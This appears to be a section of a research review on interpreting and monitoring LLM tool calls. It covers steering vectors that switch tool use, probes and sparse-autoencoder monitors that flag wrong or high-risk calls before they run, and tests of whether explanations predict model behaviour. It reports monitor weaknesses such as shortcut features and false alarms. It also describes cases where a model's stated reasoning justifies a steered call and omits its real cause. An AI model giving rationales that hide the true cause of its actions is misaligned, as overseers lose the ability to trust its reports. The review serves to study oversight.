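The results also show that a probe can be misleading. A probe could tell action prompts from analysis prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 1 onward, though at layer 1 it was presumably detecting little more than the verb. The difference along the tool-call vector stayed near zero through the first fifteen layers and grew sharply only in layers 20 to 23.

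### A default to call

Gong and colleagues found that the prompt scaffold, rather than the verb "write", mostly switched tool use on, and that the verb "discuss" switched it off. They removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability that the model would begin its response with a tool call. Their neutral requests used verbs such as "consider" and "handle".

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
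|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, schema and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| The same without the format template | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| The same without the schema | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Format template alone | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Schema replaced by neutral text of equal length | 0.731 | 0.155 |

The format template, which explains how to write a call, is enough to make a call almost certain, even when the prompt describes no tool. The schema makes the model more sensitive to what the user wants, though some of that effect comes from the added text alone, as the last row shows. The model calls a tool by default only when it has a task. It made no calls in response to greetings, empty messages or unrelated questions.

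Gong and colleagues studied what analysis verbs do by using transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and rewrite the output of an MLP block as a sum of features. In layers 20 to 23, features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the prompts as features that were more active on action prompts. The labelled group of features with the largest total contribution consisted mostly of features that pushed against the tool-call vector. One of these features was associated with words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

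Switching off the five strongest of these suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent, while switching off random suppressing features from the same layers had no such effect. Five features out of 655,360 therefore have a large effect, but most analysis prompts still produced no call without them. The tool-call vector is largely the reverse of this suppression, so adding it to an analysis prompt cancels the effect of "discuss" more than it adds a separate instruction to call.

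Whether a request suppresses a tool call depends on the available tools. Requests to "review" led to a call 4 per cent of the time with write_file available, and every time with a tool named submit_review.

The default of calling a tool might help explain why the models in When2Tool called tools on easy tasks. If the scaffold makes a call likely, a model has to suppress it whenever it can do the task alone, and "What is 20 + 20?" contains no cue against calling like the word "discuss". Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Gong and colleagues varied what the user wanted, not whether the model could do the task unaided, so it is unknown whether the need signal that probes find influences the suppressing features.

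### Outside the filtered prompts

The perfect scores on coding tasks come from favourable conditions, since Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision. A fairer test is τ²-bench, a set of long customer service conversations, where they reused the vector from the coding prompts unchanged. The conversations were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7 per cent of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it induced a call in 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model would have written text. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5 per cent of calls and induced none.

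They repeated the work on six other models, with a separate vector for each. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in the long conversations.

| Model | Calls stopped | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0 | 92.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5 | 45.0 |

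Every model's vector had a real effect, but the strength of that effect varied widely and often differed between the two directions. The oddest result came from Qwen3.5-4B, whose vector induced very few calls even though it came from the same kind of conversation as the test. So in long tasks, the vector strongly influences the decision to call a tool, but other factors also influence it.

Subtracting the vector also reduced tool calls on requests with no instruction to act, such as a remark that the user hasn't got round to something yet. It stopped 93.1 per cent of Qwen3-8B's calls on these requests, but only 35.5 per cent of Granite's. Subtracting it at a higher strength stopped all of Qwen3.5-9B's calls, but a random vector of the same size stopped 73.8 per cent of them. For that model, much of the effect may come from disturbing the hidden state in any direction.

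These experiments measure only the first output token. Gong and colleagues did not check whether the induced calls named a suitable tool or had sensible arguments. Wu and colleagues showed in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* that individual tools have their own vectors.

### Models that reason first

Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, so the model had to decide by the end of the prompt. A model that first writes several hundred tokens of reasoning could decide later. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for the decision in two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. A probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks tested.

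The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning in just over 80 per cent of cases, so the reasoning may still have changed the outcome in many of the others. Some of the early predictions may also have been easy, because one of the benchmarks, When2Call, includes prompts with no tools, which a probe could learn to recognise.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models with an averaged difference vector. It is similar to the tool-call vector but calculated from the models' own decisions about whether to call a tool. At the strongest setting, it reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed none.

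On When2Call, steering turned 62 per cent of Qwen3-4B's refusals to call a tool into calls when the model reasoned first, and 29 per cent when it didn't. The difference may be because the researchers kept adding the steering vector while the model wrote, so the vector had more chances to take effect in a longer output. Because they also added it during the reasoning, the experiment can't show that the model's state before reasoning determined the decision.

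In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool is set_volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that it can't play music and tells the user so. With steering, it still notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but concludes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and makes that call. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the reasoning often justified a reversed decision in this way instead of resisting it.

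The researchers know what caused this call, so they can tell that the model's stated reason omits the cause. A developer who saw only the log would find a weak argument followed by a matching call. The example shows that a model can justify a call that someone else imposed on it, but not how often its reasoning justifies a preference it had before it began to write.

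## Can the choice of tool, and its errors, be read before the call?

A developer would like to know which tool a model will call, and whether the call will be right, early enough to stop a mistake. "Before the call" can mean before the model writes the tool's name, or after it has written the whole call but before the software runs it. A developer could block a bad refund at either point, but only the earlier one can show a choice that the model has not yet written. The experiments at both points use open models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters.

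### One vector per tool

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu and colleagues read the model just before it names a tool. In their main experiments, the prompt lists the tools, gives the request and then begins the call, stopping after the quotation mark that precedes the tool's name. The model therefore can't decline to call a tool and can only choose which one to name.

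For each tool, they run two or three example requests that should lead to it and average the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. With hᵢⱼ for the state on example j of tool i, the tool vector is

h̄ᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ hᵢⱼ

To read a new request, they compare its hidden state with every tool vector by cosine similarity and pick the closest. To steer the model from tool a to tool b, they add a scaled difference of the two vectors to the hidden state, usually with α = 0.7:

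h ← h + α(h̄_b − h̄_a)

Neither step needs any training. A hidden state in Gemma 3 4B contains 2,560 numbers, but the method works the same way with two. Suppose two example requests for get_forecast give the states (5, 1) and (3, 1). Their average, (4, 1), is the tool vector for get_forecast. Two examples for search_web give (1, 3) and (1, 5), so its vector is (1, 4). Subtracting the get_forecast vector from the search_web vector gives (−3, 3), and steering adds 0.7 times that difference, or (−2.1, 2.1).

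| Request | Hidden state | Similarity to get_forecast | Similarity to search_web |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will it rain in Lyon tomorrow?" | (4, 2) | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| The same request, steered towards search_web | (1.9, 4.1) | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| "What is Lyon like in spring?" | (3, 2.9) | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The arithmetic guarantees that steering changes the reading, but the model may still not write search_web, so the experiments test whether it does.

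### Switching the tool

The main test used a list of 15 tools, such as get_weather, translate and set_alarm, which form 210 ordered pairs. Wu and colleagues built each tool's vector from two requests and tested the steering on a third. Eight models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters named the target tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs when steered, and in at most 1 per cent without steering. In the three models the researchers examined most closely, random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

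Most of the target tools did not suit the request, so these figures measure control over the tool's name, not whether the steered call was useful. Steering Gemma 3 4B from the alarm tool to the directions tool turned "Set alarm for 7am" into a request for a route from "current location" to "nearest hospital". The model adapted its arguments to the new schema by inventing a destination. Writing the new tool's name into the prompt produced similar arguments, so the name alone may account for them.

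Steering worked less well on real tools. On three lists of real services, with newly worded requests, it reached the target in 31–53 per cent of trials. It also worked less well with longer lists. On three models, the success rate fell from 63–75 per cent with 15 tools to 20–25 per cent with 150.

Many of the failures occur because steering at the last layer for a single step affects only the next token, and four of the 15 tools have names that start with "get". If a researcher steers a weather request towards get_news, the model writes "get", which it would have written anyway, and then finishes the name as get_weather. Each of the 11 tools with distinctive first tokens can be the target for the 14 others, which makes 154 pairs. Each of those 11 can also switch to at most one of the "get" tools, which adds 11 more, so at most 165 of the 210 pairs can switch. The three strongest models switched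 161 to 163.

### A text encoder reads the label too

To check whether the tool vectors reflect the coming call or only the topic of the request, Wu and colleagues tested a small text encoder on the same task, giving it the request but not the tool list or the model's hidden states. The encoder identified the right tool for 81 per cent of BFCL requests. Readings from the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models identified it for 53 to 74 per cent, though the models themselves named the right tool at least 90 per cent of the time.

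Reading the hidden states of the Gemma 3 4B base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, identified the right tool for 75 per cent of requests, but the model itself wrote the right tool only 3 per cent of the time. A correct reading therefore usually did not mean that the model was about to make a correct call. *Structured but Silent* (2026) investigates whether hidden states encode the capabilities a request needs before the model selects a specific tool.

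A better test changes the model's choice while keeping the request the same, as the swapped schemas do in the Lyon example. Wu and colleagues took 995 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark where the model chooses among ten similar tools, and ran each request with the tools listed in two different orders. When the model's answer changed, they checked whether the reading from one order matched the answer under that order or under the other. A predictor that saw only the request and the set of tools would match the two answers equally often.

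For Gemma 3 4B, the last-layer reading matched the answer under the same order 172 times and the other answer 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither of these two models passed the test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Gemma's hidden state therefore contained information about its own choice that the request alone could not supply. That information could be a decision or the model's interpretation of the request and the list. In a later, unplanned analysis, Qwen also passed at a middle layer when the researchers read the state after the opening of the answer.

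Other evidence shows that hidden states contain more than the broad topic. In customer service conversations where every tool concerned air travel, a trained probe predicted the next tool 61 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the most common tool would have been right only 22 to 38 per cent of the time.

### Steering or just raising a score?

At the last layer, the model scores each token by how closely the hidden state matches that token's direction. Steering towards search_web could therefore work simply by raising the score of "search". That would let a developer control the tool name without revealing anything about how the model chooses a tool.

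To test this, Wu and colleagues pushed the hidden state by the same distance along the direction for the first token of the target's name. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs switched.

| Model | Middle layer: tool vectors | Middle layer: token direction | Last layer: tool vectors | Last layer: token direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 | 2 | 119 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 125 | 45 | 150 | 165 |
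| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 6 | 125 | 159 |

At the last layer, raising the token's score works better than steering with tool vectors. Writing the token into the output also switched more pairs than the tool vectors did. In the middle layers, though, the tool vectors have an effect that the token direction mostly lacks.

The researchers chose those middle layers because the difference was largest there, and choosing them this way would tend to exaggerate it. But the tool vectors still did better at the same layers when the researchers tested different requests. They also removed the part of each steering vector that lay along any listed tool's token direction, then restored the vector's length. After this change, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches remained at the middle layers, but at most two of the 210 remained at the last layer.

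These results suggest that the tool vectors capture part, but not all, of the choice before the model turns it into a word. When the researchers copied the difference between two requests' hidden states from one run to another, the part along the steering direction had 30 to 84 per cent of the effect of the whole difference, depending on the model and layer.

### Near ties as a warning

The last request in the two-dimensional example, about Lyon in spring, is almost equally close to both tool vectors. Wu and colleagues use this kind of near tie as a warning that the model may name the wrong tool:

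gap = similarity to the closest tool − similarity to the next closest

The gap is 0.33 for the rain question and 0.02 for the spring question. On BFCL, ranking calls by this gap separated calls to the wrong tool from calls to the right one with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on three models. These estimates are uncertain because each model chose the wrong tool only 10 to 19 times.

A bigger problem is that most of this signal comes from how the researchers built the vectors. Some BFCL tools have no spare request to serve as an example, so their vectors come from their descriptions. Nearly all the errors were on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Checking whether a list meets that condition, without any language model, ranks the errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within the lists that do, the gap's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63, not much better than guessing.

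The model's own output probabilities did better. The difference in probability between the two most likely full tool names had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89, but calculating it takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt. The researchers also took the calls with the smallest gaps and replaced the model's chosen tool with the one the reading ranked highest. Accuracy fell for every model, whether they replaced the tool in 10 or 50 per cent of calls.

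### Checking a finished call

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that runs after the model has written the call. It uses the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the call to estimate how likely the call is to be wrong. If the estimate is too high, the software can block the call or ask the user before running it. Because the arguments have been written by this point, a monitor could in principle catch the wrong date for Lyon as well as the wrong tool.

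The Amazon researchers took requests from the Glaive function-calling dataset, hid the reference call and had each model write its own. They counted a call as wrong if it named a different function from the reference or if its arguments did not match after standardisation. An acceptable alternative could therefore count as an error, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to judge when two calls are equivalent. The tasks mostly involved calculations and came from five areas (everyday calculation, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping).

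The reported accuracy of up to 86.4 per cent should be compared with two alternatives. The first is to accept every call, which gives the right result whenever the model's call is correct. The second is to run the same request three times and treat disagreement between the calls as a sign of error. The table gives percentages, and the accuracy of accepting every call is calculated from the published counts.

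| Model | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of letting every call through | Wrong calls caught by the classifier | Wrong calls caught by repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86 | 76 | 53 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 57 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen-7B | 74 | 83 | 62 | 45 |

For Qwen-7B, letting every call through would have been more accurate than using the classifier, and only 34 per cent of the calls it flagged were wrong. Repeated runs reached an accuracy of about 94 per cent on all three models. Healy and colleagues write that their method has higher recall than repeated runs, but the recall figures they use for their method are averages over right and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, it has higher recall only for Qwen-7B. This comparison is rough, because the results for Llama imply that the two methods were tested on different proportions of wrong calls. The classifier's main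 advantage is that it takes less computation, since it needs only the run that produced the call.

The scores for GPT-OSS and Llama may include examples from training. The researchers say they set aside a fifth of the examples for testing, but the published counts for these models add up to all 2,411. The paper's abstract describes the method as particularly good at detecting wrong parameters, but the researchers don't break the results down by type of error, so readers can't confirm this from the reported scores.

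### Do error probes learn about errors?

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea more broadly. They ran 18 open models on 750 BFCL tasks, left out the models that made too many errors, and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the call. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. The probes worked best in the middle to late layers, which suggests that the last layer was not the best choice for Healy and colleagues. They also worked better in 70-billion-parameter models than in those with about 8 billion.

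The probes outperformed a measure of how improbable the call was under the model, which scored an average of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones. Probes trained on wrong values, missing parameters and broken syntax could also often detect invented names, wrong data types and unnecessary calls, which they were not trained on, with an AUROC above 0.75. Yeats and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

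A simpler possibility is that a probe could predict errors largely from the programming language. Llama-3.3-70B got at least 95 per cent of the Python tasks right, but only 58 per cent of the Java tasks and 76 per cent of the JavaScript tasks. Java and JavaScript made up a fifth of the tasks but accounted for about 54 of the model's 79 errors. A rule that flagged every Java or JavaScript call, without looking inside the model, would have an AUROC of about 0.77. A probe that learned much the same rule might carry over to new types of error because those errors also occur in the harder languages.

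A second dataset, with about 35,000 Python tasks from Glaive, avoids this shortcut. Probes on five models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on it, even when the only errors were wrong values of the right type. These errors matter most here because schema validation can't catch them. But when the researchers trained probes for wrong values on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75, so much of what the probes learn seems specific to the data. Neither group reports a control that uses only the text of the request and the call, which would show how much the hidden states add.

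False alarms are also a practical obstacle. When set to catch 90 per cent of wrong calls, the probes on the 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34 per cent of right ones, and those on the smaller models flagged 50 to 60 per cent. If a large model made 1,000 calls and got 900 right, using the probe to block flagged calls would stop 90 of the 100 wrong calls but also about 306 right ones. That might be acceptable for calls that transfer money, but not for calls that fetch weather forecasts.

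### Features that people can inspect

A probe on raw hidden states gives a score but no reason for it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) use sparse autoencoders to try to make the monitor easier to understand. A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state as a small number of active features, and researchers try to label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

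Two researchers at Barclays studied GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on multi-step tasks from an NVIDIA dataset. Before each action, they averaged the hidden states over the last 32 tokens, turned them into features at several layers and trained two linear probes on selected features. One predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool action is low, medium or high risk.

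Both labels come from the dataset, not the model. A step is labeled as needing a tool if the reference run called one there. Unlike the labels used by Sun and colleagues, this label doesn't measure whether this particular model could have managed without the tool. The risk labels depend on keywords, with searches counted as low risk, writing a file as medium, and sending an email or changing a password as high.

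The table compares probes on the features with probes on raw hidden states. It shows their accuracy on held-out steps from the same dataset and on BFCL without retraining.

| Prediction | GPT-OSS: features | GPT-OSS: raw states | Gemma: features | Gemma: raw states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, held-out | 75.3 | 81.8 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| Tool need, BFCL | 87.6 | 84.7 | 77.7 | 81.9 |
| Risk, held-out | 90.3 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 96.3 |
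| Risk, BFCL | 46.6 | 52.2 | 43.7 | 52.9 |

Raw hidden states predicted better than the features on all the held-out tests and on three of the four BFCL comparisons. Tatsat and Shater accept this and argue only that the features are more useful for auditing.

Some of the high percentages partly reflect unbalanced data. About 89 per cent of GPT-OSS's held-out tool steps were low risk, so always predicting low risk would have done nearly as well as the feature probe. It is more informative that the probe found 49 of the 69 high-risk steps. Judging from the models' published error rates, about 88 per cent of BFCL steps needed a tool, so always predicting a tool would have matched the best result for tool need and clearly beaten both of Gemma's results.

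The held-out result for tool need is stronger evidence, because only about half of the held-out steps needed a tool. The feature probe flagged about three-quarters of the cases where GPT-OSS failed to make a required call. It also gave a false alarm on 23 per cent of the held-out steps that needed no tool.

The feature labels suggest what the probes have learned. The strongest features for tool need in GPT-OSS include "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". These seem to describe kinds of text in which tool calls are common, rather than a judgement that the model needs help. Gemma's strongest features for risk mostly concern passwords and logging in, as one would expect when the high-risk label covers tools with names such as "modifypassword". An auditor who saw these features would have good reason to suspect that the monitor might miss dangerous actions that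 don't involve passwords, a weakness that would be harder to diagnose in a raw probe.

Tatsat and Shater also tested which features their monitor depends on by setting selected features to zero and rerunning the probe on ten steps per model. Removing the top ten features reversed four of the ten predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing the top 200 reversed only one for Gemma. This experiment changes only the probe's input, so it has no effect on the model's call. They state that only an intervention during generation could show whether the features control the call. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call: Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, do steer models along such features and change how often they call a tool.

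### Predicting, causing and explaining

Something can predict a tool call without helping to produce it. The text encoder predicted the right tool on BFCL, although it was not part of the model. A feature that responds to numbers may also play no part in producing a tool call, however well it predicts one.

Steering goes further than prediction because it changes the call, but it can do so without explaining how the model chooses. Writing "search" at the start of the tool's name will usually produce a call to search_web, but this doesn't show what the model would have chosen by itself. The results from the middle layers are more useful because they suggest that the difference between two tool vectors overlaps with something the model uses when it chooses.

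A developer who knew all this would still not know why the model switched from get_forecast to search_web when the schemas changed places. An explanation has to show how the change in the prompt changed the model's internal state, and how that changed the call. Wu and colleagues leave open how a model computes its preference among tools, but their vectors could help to investigate it. A researcher could run the Lyon question with the schemas in both orders and measure how far the swap moves the hidden state from get_forecast's vector towards search_web's. They could then undo only that movement in the swapped run. If the model went back to get_forecast, the order of the schemas would have influenced the choice at least partly through this movement. If it still called search_web, the order must also have affected the choice in some other way.

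## Do explanations help an observer predict tool calls?

An explanation would be useful to a developer if reading the model's rationale for calling get_forecast helped them predict what the model will do with the next request, or with a different list of tools. They wouldn't need to know how the order of the schemas changes a hidden state. Simulatability measures how well an observer can make such predictions. Nobody seems to have measured it for people reading explanations of tool calls. The nearest evidence comes from people and models predicting answers to yes/no questions, models predicting the effects of prompt edits, and people checking agents' work.

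### Measuring the gain

The observer sees a request, the model's output and a changed version of the request, and predicts what the model will do with the changed version. The observer then predicts again with the explanation in view. The score is the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Without the subtraction, an explanation would get credit for easy predictions. Anyone who has seen the model call get_forecast for Lyon will expect the same call for Marseille. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

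normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction right, and a negative value means that it misled the observer.

Suppose the model writes that it called get_forecast because the user wants the weather for a particular day and get_forecast accepts a date. The results in this table are invented.

| Change to the prompt | What the model calls | Prediction without the rationale | Prediction with the rationale |
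|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille instead of Lyon | get_forecast | get_forecast | get_forecast |
| Friday instead of tomorrow | get_forecast | get_forecast | get_forecast |
| The user asks how much rain Lyon usually gets in March | search_web | get_forecast | search_web |
| get_forecast no longer accepts a date | search_web | get_forecast | search_web |
| The two schemas change places | search_web | get_forecast | get_forecast |

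The rationale raises the observer's accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent, a gain of 0.4 and a normalised gain of 0.67, even though it leaves out the order of the list. If the researcher had tested only swapped lists, the gain would have been zero. A simulatability score therefore depends on which changes the researcher tries, so a useful test has to include the ones that matter to the developer.

Randomness in the model's output also complicates prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and argues against treating a single run as definitive. For tool calls, the observer could predict how often the model will choose search_web across many runs.

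Besides the choice of tool, a call contains arguments, such as a place and a date. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to free text, where nobody could predict the exact wording. They split each explanation into small pieces of information and checked how many of the expected pieces appeared in the model's new output. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share was 81 to 89 per cent for news summaries and 51 to 59 per cent for medical suggestions. Tool calls are easier to score, because an observer can predict the tool, the place and the date separately. Separate scores could show that a rationale helps an observer predict the date but not the tool.

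### Why ratings are not enough

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divide evaluations of explanations into three kinds. In application-grounded evaluation, people do a real task, such as repairing a faulty agent. In human-grounded evaluation, they do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation computes some property of the explanation without involving people.

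Simulatability tests with people are human-grounded. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes two versions that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person works out how to change an input so that the output changes. Most recent studies of "counterfactual simulatability" use forward simulation on an edited input. Many also use a language model instead of a person to predict the output, so they are functionally grounded.

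Asking people how clear they find an explanation is also human-grounded, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation helps them predict tool calls. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about when events happened, using four kinds of written reasoning. These were the raw reasoning of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations of it, and correct reasoning that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts. A hundred people, 25 for each kind, then rated five examples.

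Training on R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people rated that reasoning lowest. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.46 for being easy to follow step by step, compared with 4.84 for the program's reasoning, and 4.65 for being demanding to read, compared with 2.31. The program's reasoning, which they rated highest, was among the least useful for training. A developer who chooses a style of reasoning for its effect on accuracy may therefore get logs that people struggle to read.

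These ratings show little about whether the reasoning helps anyone predict what a model will do. Participants rated "predictability" by whether readers could anticipate the next steps of the reasoning, and they rated one of the "faithfulness" items by whether the reasoning fitted the facts provided. No participant had to predict an answer and find out whether the prediction was right.

### People and model judges

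Hong and Roth showed 28 student volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a changed one. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

After observers saw the explanation, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. They made 100 predictions for each of seven ways of changing the question, so the gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of that gain could come from seeing the question a second time, since everyone first predicted without the explanation. The largest gain, six points, came when the changed question included extra background facts. Accuracy fell by two points for questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

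The participants' notes suggest that they predicted well when the explanation contained a rule that applied directly to the new question. The explanation was less useful when the new question changed a condition it didn't cover, and sometimes a persuasive detail led them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

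Language models appeared to benefit far more than people. Hong and Roth report average gains of about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo as the observer and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent after it read GPT-4's reasoning. Most of that gain came from predicting more often. It offered a prediction on 91.4 per cent of the questions, up from 56.6 per cent, while its accuracy on those predictions rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent.

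Model judges were also poor substitutes for individual people. Their yes/no predictions matched the human ones about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Models may be better substitutes in simpler tasks. When Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check whether a text contained a piece of information, it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 between the model and the annotators, and from 0.35 to 0.76 among the annotators.

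The most favourable evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who used only models as observers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. They paired each question with another from the same real dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Across 7,000 pairs, explanations from every model improved the five observers' predictions, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

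However, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. As with the swapped schemas, the stated reason applied equally well after the change.

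### What does a model's behaviour depend on?

Those studies change questions in ways that the researchers chose in advance. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to study causes that nobody had chosen, so they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that finds odd behaviour and tests what it depends on. Their example of an invented file name came from this system, which works in four steps:

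1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them.
3. Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 experiments. The model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A model acting as judge scores how well the experiments support Opus's explanation of the behaviour.

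In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma 3 27B called Get Channel Goals with the channel "xqc". That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value for a different tool, Get Pinned Chat. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour, so Gemma had been copying the value from the schema of a tool it wasn't calling. The call would pass a syntax check, since "xqc" is a valid channel name.

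Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims for an observer to judge. Each claim predicts that a particular edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the claims in between. This gap reduces labelling errors due to chance. With 30 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 13 points, so when the measured change is 30 points, the underlying change could easily be above or below 30. The false claims are still plausible, because Opus had considered each edit worth testing.

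The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In three further conditions, it could also query a tool that reads the hidden states of the model under study, up to five times. The three tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about hidden states; a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of a hidden state; and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUROC for Opus and two other observers on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

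| What the observer has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any observer, and two clearly made Gemini perform worse. The tools also didn't help Opus with claims about Qwen3-8B, and allowing more queries made no difference.

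The tools' outputs did influence the observers. The outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the edited part as the cause in only three. In an earlier run on the Twitch case, Opus, with only the transcript, noticed where the name "xqc" came from and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would matter. The autoencoder's descriptions of the hidden states at "xqc" mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its probability to 0.32.

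This result isn't evidence against steering or activation patching, the methods Gong and colleagues used to find their tool-call vector. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because an observer that could intervene would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. They also left open whether better tools could find the connection in the same hidden states.

The study is also only weak evidence about tool calls. All the observers were models. About 91 per cent of the prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, about 6 per cent from two datasets of tool calls, and the rest from a set of conversations with system prompts. Karvonen and colleagues don't report results for tool calls separately, so they could have missed an interpretability tool that helped with tool calls but not with chat.

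Karvonen and colleagues turned off any thinking mode in most of their experiments, but one example from Qwen3-8B with thinking on closely resembles the schema swap. A user asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 answers, and reasoned that the show was a big hit. When the show was moved to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers, whereas an observer who believed the stated reason would have predicted no change.

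### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript with a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. For Lyon, the question might be "If the two schemas changed places, would you call a different tool?" This question addresses list order directly, which the Detail template does not.

They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both became much better at judging claims from new investigations, including investigations whose prompts came from a different source, an automated tool for testing how models behave in risky situations. On these claims, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

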